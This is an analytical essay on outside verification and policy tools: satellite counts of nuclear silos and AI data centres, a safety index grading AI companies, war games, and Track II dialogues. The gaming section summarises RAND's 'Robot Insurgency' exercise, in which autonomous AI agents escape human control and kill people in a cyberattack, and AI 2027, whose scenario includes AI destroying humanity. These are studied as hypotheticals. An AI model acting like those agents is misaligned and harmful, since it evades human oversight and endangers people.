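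Gusterson's main case is the simulation NRDC published in 2001 of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the secret American plan for nuclear war. Members of Congress funded nuclear weapons but could not see the plan, so they could not judge how many weapons it required. NRDC wanted to give them information they could use in debate.

Its analysts collected the numbers and explosive power of American warheads, the fallout each type would produce, the locations of Russian targets, satellite images, census data, weather records and declassified details of earlier war plans. They then wrote a computer program that assigned warheads to targets using what was publicly known of the military planners' rules. It gave hardened targets, such as missile silos, more powerful warheads and often two each.

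NRDC simulated two kinds of attack on Russia:

- An attack on its nuclear forces, using about 1,300 warheads, would kill 8 to 12 million people.
- An attack on its cities, using 3 per cent of the more than 7,000 long-range warheads in the American arsenal, would kill or injure up to 50 million.

Three per cent of 7,000 warheads is 210. The estimate for cities includes the injured, so it is not directly comparable with the deaths from an attack on nuclear forces. The results still gave Congress a public estimate of the harm to civilians from a strike aimed only at weapons, and of how few warheads would devastate Russia's cities.

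People told the analysts privately that their simulation was quite close to the real plan, though nobody outside government could confirm this. NRDC staff briefed members of Congress, but Gusterson knows of no effect on the plan. He says the exercise "surely played a part" in building pressure among experts and former officials for deeper cuts, but he offers no evidence that separates its effect from that of other campaigns at the time.

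### Missile silos in the Chinese desert

When SIPRI described its methods in June 2021, it noted that US agencies kept predicting that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, but cautioned that many earlier American projections about China had proved exaggerated. About two weeks later, the *Washington Post* reported that researchers in California had found what looked like 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province.

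Decker Eveleth spotted the Chinese ICBM silos in commercial satellite images while he was a fellow at the Middlebury Institute's centre for nonproliferation studies. Lewis and Eveleth (2021) explain in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that the search built on their earlier work cataloguing the units of China's missile force. The images came from Planet, a San Francisco company that photographs the same places frequently. According to Middlebury, the repeated images allowed Eveleth to establish that construction began in March 2020 and that most of it had taken place since February 2021.

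On 26 July, Korda and Kristensen announced that they had found another field, with about 110 silos, near Hami in Xinjiang. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* describes a site of about 800 square kilometres, 380 km from the Yumen field. In August, a US Air Force research institute publicised a third field, in Inner Mongolia, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*.

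China neither confirmed nor denied that it was building silos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, reported suggestions that they were foundations for wind turbines. Kristensen and Korda (2021) replied that their images, together with apparent confirmations from US officials, pointed to hundreds of silos. US Strategic Command said the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. The analysts and the officials were citing each other. The officials' agreement was some evidence because they had their own satellites, but the public could not see what they had seen.

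Analysts also could not tell from the number of silos how many missiles China would put in them. The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten* discussed the possibility of a shell game, in which China would move a small number of missiles among many silos. This could protect a small deterrent, because an attacker aiming two warheads at each of the 230 silos at Yumen and Hami would need 460, even if most silos were empty. But China could instead be racing to catch up. If every silo held a missile with three warheads, the two fields alone would have 690, more than Kristensen and Korda now estimate for China's entire arsenal.

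The discovery of the Chinese missile silos was useful to people who wanted more nuclear weapons, because American officials could point to evidence of a Chinese build-up without revealing secret intelligence. In 2023 a commission set up by Congress recommended changes to American nuclear forces, partly because China's growing arsenal would give those forces more targets. The commission had access to classified information, so it might have reached the same view without the institutes' work. Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base analysts say* quotes the *Global Times* accusing American institutes of hyping the silos to justify upgrading the US arsenal. The newspaper also said that American pressure would make China more eager to build up its own deterrent. Defense News' *US military warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* carried another Chinese call for a stronger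 nuclear force.

The Arms Control Association instead credited Lewis and Eveleth with starting a public debate about how the two countries could avoid an arms race, which was closer to what Gusterson had in mind. But in this case outside analysts had checked a government's claim about a rival and found strong support for it. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields. SIPRI's estimate of the Chinese arsenal has risen from about 350 warheads in 2021 to 620, so the prediction it had treated with suspicion now looks likely to come true.

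### From cooling towers to chips

Data centres are not officially secret in the way nuclear arsenals are, but their owners often do not disclose what is inside. Epoch AI publishes estimates for 99 of them and puts their combined capacity at 15.7 gigawatts. It finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and looks for construction permits, which often state how many backup generators a site will have.

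Modern AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centres need cooling equipment outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units and measure the fans. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. Dividing the IT power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the other hardware, gives the number of chips. For example, a Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model put their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and a permit gave a flow of water that works out at about 212.

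In November 2026, Cottier and Bye applied the method to a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They ruled out one zone of the campus because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The rest of the calculation follows, with some details from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

1. Four completed buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.
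2. Reports put the share of racks in use in the surrounding area at about 76 per cent, which reduces the total to about 216 megawatts.
3. Three of the buildings appear to be running, and they account for 170 megawatts. The signs include water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghosts around the fans, which appear in satellite images when the blades are moving.
4. Estimates of Huawei's sales suggest that these buildings hold about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model.
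5. A 910C does about 0.76 times as much work as Nvidia's H100, so the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s.

Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that Epoch ranks as the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, in China. Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3 and 12 per cent of its capacity. That range is wide, but Horinger is much smaller even at the upper end.

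Epoch's estimate for Horinger comes mainly from images and sales figures, whereas its *Largest AI Data Center* says that the owner of Colossus 2 disclosed the types and numbers of its chips. Comparing single sites also doesn't measure the gap in computing power between China and the United States. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, which together would match almost 700,000 H100s. Most of those Huawei chips must be outside Horinger.

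Epoch's cooling model could in theory be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, though Epoch thinks 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. But Epoch adjusted the model after comparing it with reference data, and a fair test would use sites that played no part in the adjustment. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause large errors. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor fans, so the model does not work on it.

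Undiscovered data centres are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. An earlier dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), captured only 10 to 20 per cent. Small sites are the easiest to miss. The counts also go out of date quickly because, by Epoch's estimate, the capacity of the largest known data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

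Nuclear analysts have helped apply the technique to data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a contributor to Epoch's project, compares company announcements with photographs. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the frame seems not to have neared completion until August. In Memphis, local authorities had offered Elon Musk's company xAI permits for 15 gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra ones. The Memphis case is a clearer success for outside auditing than NRDC's war plan, perhaps because there was a legal limit that someone could enforce.

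The Federation's report also notes that in 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz questioned how much images could reveal about the number and type of chips. Epoch has to infer these details from sales data, which partly supports their doubt. The method also depends on which images a few companies take and sell. New images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering an area the size of the Hami silo field once would cost at least $12,000. Clouds can hide a site, and photographs don't show who is using the chips.

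### Grading companies on their own evidence

Photographs also cannot show how carefully a company tests its models, so outsiders depend largely on documents the company chooses to publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses these documents to grade nine AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Staff at the institute collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test its models before release and protects whistleblowers. They also gather safety benchmark results, news reports and survey answers. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the six areas that match their expertise and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades. In July 2026 Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed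 by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute cannot verify the companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor safety practices from poor disclosure. Answering its survey is one of the indicators, and the four companies that did not answer received the four lowest scores. They may be the least careful companies or only the least open ones.

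Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute organised that statement, so the index partly measures agreement with the institute's own policy. The institute also chose the reviewers and keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how far the experts disagreed. The index gives no margin of error such as Epoch publishes, and the difference between Z.ai's score of 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is probably not meaningful.

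Some of its findings are easier to check than the grades. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding. Anyone can check the finding by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' published policies, without trusting the institute, its reviewers or the companies' accounts of what they do in private.

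## How games and scenarios are used to test policy

Institutes run policy games to explore what officials would do with missiles or chips in a crisis, which can't be learned by counting them. Participants play governments or senior officials and respond to invented events.

A game's designers first write a scenario that describes a crisis and how it came about. Teams of players discuss their options and send their moves to a control team. The control team decides the results of the moves, acts for any country without a team of its own, and gives the players a new situation. Analysts record the players' decisions, their reasons and the options they rejected. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games at RAND that each took three or four people two to four weeks to prepare and run. The players were needed for only parts of a few days.

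### Two rival games at RAND

RAND's mathematicians built a political game in 1954, hoping to test Cold War strategies scientifically. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history that draws on RAND's archives, explains that the players ran 19 countries with simple economies between them, and that fixed rules determined the results of their moves. Under one rule, a hydrogen bomb attack destroyed half of a country's capital and 30 per cent of its population and armed forces. In one round, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player for the Middle East then occupied both countries.

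RAND's social scientists thought this design ridiculous and made their own, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. For the last round, three senior diplomats from the State Department joined RAND specialists for a month of almost full-time play. There were American, Soviet and Western European teams. The Soviet and European players had to act as they thought their governments would, but the Americans could try any strategy. Teams moved in secret, and the referees could leak a move to the other side or spread false information about it. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people.

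The Soviet team modernised its forces while following a peaceful foreign policy, which divided NATO. The European players would not pay for new forces until someone convinced them that the strategy made sense, and they grew more worried about casualties from atomic war in Europe. The French team's changing commitments frustrated the Americans. The allies' discussions produced an analysis of the conditions on which the United States might share nuclear weapons with them, which RAND's staff considered one of the game's most useful results. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds.

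*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes this restraint to the game's realism, which made players feel responsible for the consequences. One of the social scientists, W. P. Davison, noticed that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to make decisions. The explanation is plausible, but the two games also differed in their rules, their secrecy and the professions of their players. The mathematicians' players may simply have been trying out the rules.

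### Effects on policy

Two of the game's designers, Goldhamer and Speier (1959), recommended it in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* for teaching, for testing a strategy before it was used, and for finding research questions. The game's best-documented effect on government was on training. One of the diplomats was so impressed that by 1958 the State Department was considering the game for its own courses. MIT adopted the design. The political scientist Reid Pauly later studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972 and found that players had used nuclear weapons in only two.

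Thomas Schelling, whose writing on arms control had already reached the Kennedy administration, ran crisis games about Berlin for officials in September 1961. Two months earlier he had advised the president on using nuclear weapons to bargain, but in the games he found it hard to get the players into a war at all. In 1964 the Pentagon held a game on Vietnam, Sigma II, whose players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. The game suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not make it give up, but the Johnson administration started bombing a few months later.

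The strongest claim for a game's influence concerns Proud Prophet. According to War Room, a US Army War College publication, Schelling also proposed this game, suggesting it to Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger in November 1981 as a test of existing war plans. Weinberger agreed but wanted to hide his involvement from the players because he feared it would affect their decisions or leak to the Soviet Union. According to the Hoover Institution, the National Defense University ran the game in June 1983 with people from the State Department, the CIA and the military commands.

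The strategist Paul Bracken wrote in 2012 that the 1983 war game Proud Prophet ended in a nuclear war with half a billion dead, and that officials afterwards stopped talking about limited nuclear strikes and other ideas that had failed in the game. He may be right, but Reagan and his advisers had other reasons to become more careful that year, including a Soviet war scare in November. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger took part in Proud Prophet himself, so it had a much better chance of influencing policy than a game at an institute, whose results have to reach an official through a report.

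### From nuclear proliferation to rogue AI

In the early 1990s RAND developed a shorter kind of exercise, called "The Day After". *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) reports on the original series, which RAND ran for the US Air Force. Teams read that someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or another country, and then had to propose a policy. RAND soon applied the method to other subjects. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise in which players faced computer attacks during a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia. RAND ran it six times in the first half of 1995, changing it as it went along.

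RAND's exercises on advanced AI follow the same pattern. For two hours, ten to sixteen people play a committee of the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs the players, they discuss what to recommend, then a second briefing changes the situation, usually for the worse. Some groups finish by considering what the government could have done beforehand. Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with different people.

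The team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition. RAND has published reports on these three scenarios (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025; Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025; Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) and on others, all under the title *Infinite Potential*.

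| Scenario | Runs | What happens | What the players' advice depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year; an American company then says it has built it and asks for government support | Whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later officials learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible | Who was behind the attack |
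| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups try to make similar weapons | Whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat, and whether to restrict models or pursue particular groups |

In Robot Insurgency, players did not know whether the attack came from China or from AI agents that had escaped human control. If China was responsible, they thought the United States should treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If AI agents were responsible, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so players in every group wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over. All four groups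 wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but doubted that the government could do it.

In Two Moonshots, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The exercise showed that the players' disagreement about policy came from different beliefs about the technology, but it did not settle which group was right.

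*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) also reports that governments in the simulated crisis had to depend on what the AI developer chose to tell them, and that international negotiations moved too slowly to help.

### AI 2027

A scenario can also stand alone as a story for officials to read. The best-known example in AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, published in April 2025. Its main author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI. The team wrote the story one period at a time, working out what would follow from the last, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on trends in computing, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and improves very quickly.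 In one ending the AI destroys humanity, and in the other the leading company slows down in time to keep control.

Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. When asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. His remarks are unusually good evidence that a scenario reached a senior official, but they do not show that it changed a decision. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

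Unlike most games, *AI 2027* made dated predictions that people could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted, and they later raised this figure to about 75 per cent. They also changed their forecasts several times. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they were somewhat more confident.

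Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance before 2029. In the update, the group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

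Their main reason was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the increase. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a bigger acceleration than *AI 2027* had expected by then, and puts actual progress about five months ahead of the scenario. The team's own model had put the probability of such an acceleration at less than 4 per cent.

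The revision depends heavily on this one report. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. The public version also left out the evidence that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change. Even so, the team's simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in a straight line, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) records that many other people reconsidered their forecasts at the same time, but they were responding to the same report, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to. All these dates came from measurements and models of AI progress, and could have changed in the same way without any story or game.

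### How far to trust a game

Players in a game respond to the scenario its designers give them. Robot Insurgency was designed to emphasise the loss of control over AI, and players learned in the second briefing that it had happened. Their advice is therefore not evidence of how likely it is. RAND's analysts also searched their notes for "capabilities" and "playbooks" that the government should develop, so they were unlikely to conclude that it needed none.

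The control team can also influence the outcome. In one game Averch and Lavin describe, the American team heard that a third country had not answered its message, while the Soviet team heard that the same country was wavering. The Soviet team then offered to accept American terms. The control team wanted the crisis to continue, so it changed what the third country did. The games also had no ambassadors who could talk privately, and players tended to read a diplomatic note without a military move as weakness. Averch and Lavin thought this helped make the crises escalate. They concluded that such games predict poorly and are better at producing ideas for other research to test.

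A few runs are also weak evidence of what most officials would do. If only half of all possible groups would choose a policy, four groups in a row would still choose it about 6 per cent of the time. Results depend on who plays, too. Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former officials, and one group of 12 had nine junior analysts and one official. Pauly found that experienced officials and strategists were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than other players, so games with students or junior staff could make escalation look too likely.

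RAND staff have argued about these problems for decades. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Schelling and his colleagues Robert Levine and William Jones exchanged papers in 1964 on the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games, and Levine republished the papers in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant. Shubik and Brewer argued in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (1971) that games without fixed rules are unscientific because nobody can replicate them.

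Practitioners reply that games are not meant to predict events. Girven says RAND's AI exercises are meant to prepare officials by helping them learn, before a crisis begins, which decisions and tools they would need. Schelling defended games on the grounds that nobody, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent in a game can confront them with one. These are good reasons to play, but they do not justify using a game to decide which danger deserves the most money. It is also hard to show that players are better prepared afterwards, since that would require comparing them with similar officials who had not played.

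Some researchers have tried to turn games into experiments. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a game that they could record, then run again with one or more conditions changed. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes newer games, SIGNAL and Tantalus, which collect data from large numbers of players. In Tantalus, players choose an action before they receive threats from other players, so researchers can see whether a threat changes their choice.

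In 2023 Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published the results of a game with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a cyberweapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Contrary to some theorists' fears, vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but teams with the cyberweapon tended to become overconfident and attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Comparing the teams shows how these conditions affected choices in the game, but there has been no real crisis of this kind to check the results against.

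RAND could do something similar with its AI exercises, and Smith and colleagues say they plan to look for trends once they have enough runs of a scenario. So far they have made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to improve the discussion, which makes the groups harder to compare. In a controlled version, RAND could tell half the groups, chosen at random, that China was behind the attack and the other half that it was a rogue AI.

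## How unofficial dialogues feed official talks

Track II dialogues let experts ask people from a rival country how their government would react, which experts in a policy game have to guess. The American diplomat Joseph Montville and the psychiatrist William Davidson introduced the term in 1981 to distinguish such contacts from official negotiations, or Track I. By then scientists had been holding such meetings for more than twenty years.

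### The steps of a dialogue

A dialogue usually begins when an institute in one country finds a partner in another and a donor to fund it. Each side picks its own team. Organisers want experts whose own government will listen to them, so they often invite retired generals, former diplomats and scientists who advise ministries. Organisers also try to keep the same people from one meeting to the next.

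Participants speak for themselves, and many dialogues follow the Chatham House Rule, under which anyone may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else attended. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, says in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people are more candid when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public.

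The teams may then exchange papers, work through an imaginary crisis or write joint recommendations. Afterwards each team briefs its own government. Officials can adopt an idea, raise it in formal talks without mentioning its source, or ignore it. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in talks with China on AI, says governments have "total deniability" about the results. Deniability makes the talks safer to hold, but it also makes a government's silence hard to interpret. Edelman adds that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies of every issue.

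These meetings can help each side learn how the other thinks. In March 2024 American and Chinese experts met in Shanghai for their first unofficial nuclear talks in five years. The Americans asked whether China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese participants replied that China could win without them. The Americans learned what well-connected analysts in China were prepared to say, though Chinese leaders might act differently in a war.

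Governments also use Track II dialogues to try out their own proposals. China cut off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, then the senior China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that American officials used unofficial dialogues to float ideas about how, at what level and on which topics the talks might resume. They then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts at their summit in California in November 2023. Beran is about to lead a non-profit that runs such dialogues, so she has an interest in their reputation, but she took part in these events as an official.

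### Pugwash and the black boxes

Many later dialogues copied the Pugwash conferences. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. Two years later, 22 people from ten countries, including three from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, ran the Pugwash organisation for its first sixteen years.

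Soviet scientists needed the Communist Party's approval to attend the Pugwash conferences, which some Americans considered a propaganda exercise. In 1961, the staff of a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a hostile analysis of them. But the party's control was also useful to Western officials, because if a Soviet scientist made a proposal at Pugwash, the authorities in Moscow had probably not forbidden it.

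In 1962 the official talks on a nuclear test ban were stuck on inspections. When seismometers recorded something that could be an earthquake or an underground explosion, the Americans wanted to send a team to look. Soviet officials regarded such visits as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed unmanned seismic stations, which became known as black boxes. Each station would contain sealed instruments that the host country could not tamper with, and an international commission would examine the recordings. With more data from inside the Soviet Union, fewer events would remain unexplained and the Americans would need fewer visits.

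The Soviet government took up the idea within about three months. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, offering three unmanned stations and two or three inspections a year. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections earlier but withdrew that offer in 1961.

Khrushchev believed he was accepting American terms. He wrote that the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister in October that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean remembered mentioning eight to ten. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had attended Pugwash conferences, had also discussed the number of inspections with the Soviet geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov. By the American account, Wiesner had only suggested that a low Soviet offer would let Kennedy reduce the American demand, and that the two sides could then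 compromise.

In the nuclear test ban talks, the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union kept its offer at three. In April 1963 Khrushchev complained to a visiting American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept inspections and the Americans had then made him look foolish. The treaty that the two governments and Britain signed that August did not cover underground tests.

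The scientists had solved part of a technical problem, but they could not settle how many inspections each government would accept. Dean and Wiesner both held government posts, so the confusion was not really the fault of Pugwash. It arose because a listener in any informal talk may mistake a suggestion for an offer. The misunderstanding may not have decided the outcome, since Kennedy would have struggled to win two-thirds of the Senate for a complete ban even with more inspections.

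### Scientists and missile defence

At another Pugwash conference, in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Ruina had directed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Most of the Soviet scientists disagreed, as Kosygin would with McNamara three years later.

Pugwash conferences were short and had grown large, so Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, wanted a small group that could keep returning to the same subject. From 1964 he and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led a Soviet-American study group on disarmament that met until the mid-1970s. Its American members included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor.

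By the end of 1967 Soviet members of the group had become more willing to consider limits on missile defences. In June 1968 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss them. Official talks were due to begin that autumn, but the United States postponed them after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and they did not start until November 1969. The scientists kept meeting during the delay. Pugwash held conferences in Nice in September 1968 and in the Soviet resort of Sochi a year later.

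The sequence fits Adler's account, in which scientific contacts brought an American idea to Moscow, but Soviet experts could also reach the same conclusion by themselves. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and did not attend these meetings, wrote to the leadership in July 1967 in favour of an agreement with the United States to hold back on missile defences. Soviet engineers also knew that the Galosh system could do little against a large attack. In September 1967 the United States announced that it would build its own system, which gave Soviet leaders something to gain from a limit. The contacts probably helped Soviet officials understand what the Americans wanted and why, but the other reasons for the change might have been enough without them.

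### When contacts changed Soviet policy

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista tried to explain why such meetings sometimes affected Soviet policy and often did not. The book covers nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. A handful of people made the important decisions in the Soviet Union, so foreign scientists could achieve little unless a Soviet colleague had access to them. But if the leader was persuaded, no legislature or lobby was likely to stop the policy. In the United States, scientists could get a hearing much more easily but had far more trouble turning it into a decision.

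Evangelista's argument also depends on who the leader was. Khrushchev was sometimes willing to overrule his generals, and Gorbachev came to power in 1985 looking for new ideas. Under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, the armed forces and the defence industry had more control over military questions. The ABM Treaty therefore fits the argument less easily, because Soviet policy on missile defence changed under Brezhnev.

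Evangelista's evidence is strongest for the 1980s. Yevgeny Velikhov, who had arranged the American seismic stations in Kazakhstan, and other Soviet scientists argued that the Soviet Union could cheaply counter the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence plan, and did not need to copy it. American critics of the plan had made the same argument to them for years. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on the programme a condition for the INF Treaty, which he and Reagan signed that December.

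Other scholars attribute Gorbachev's concessions to a failing economy or to American pressure. A shortage of money gives a government a reason to cut weapons, but the government still has to judge which risks are safe to take, and scientists could help with that. Gorbachev welcomed their advice, but he already wanted to spend less on weapons, so it is difficult to say how much they changed his mind.

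### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and national security since October 2019. At a public event recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, recalled that by 2018 people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players at Go, a board game that many had expected to remain too hard for computers. Meserole and his colleagues chose talks between two countries because they thought that rules on nuclear weapons had started between the superpowers and spread from there.

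According to Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, Brookings approached CISS's chair, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, at a forum in Beijing in July 2019. The two teams first met three months later. They met in third countries, or by video during the Covid pandemic, and Meserole said they published nothing for the first few years. He also thought dinners and private conversations had helped build trust, and that having met in person before the talks moved to video was a great advantage.

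Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on subjects such as the ways AI systems can fail. Meserole thought these memos were among the group's most useful work. If American officers believe that China does not understand the dangers of a new system and will deploy it anyway, they have a reason to hurry and skip their own safety checks, and Chinese officers could reason the same way. A memo showing that the other side's experts understand the dangers weakens that reason, at least for anyone who believes those experts influence their government.

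The teams also used games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who had run the experiment with cyberweapons and nuclear command systems, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident but players could not tell which country the weapon belonged to. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two sides took turns supplying the scenario, and Schneider said their choices showed which dangers each side worried about most.

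Language caused more trouble than the organisers had expected, so a joint working group compiled a glossary, which the two institutes published in August 2024. American and Chinese scientists had already produced a glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008, and Xiao was encouraged by another nuclear glossary that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after a decade of difficult discussions.

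The first six terms included lethality, autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams set out and compared how each government's agencies defined each term, and did not try to write definitions that both sides could accept.

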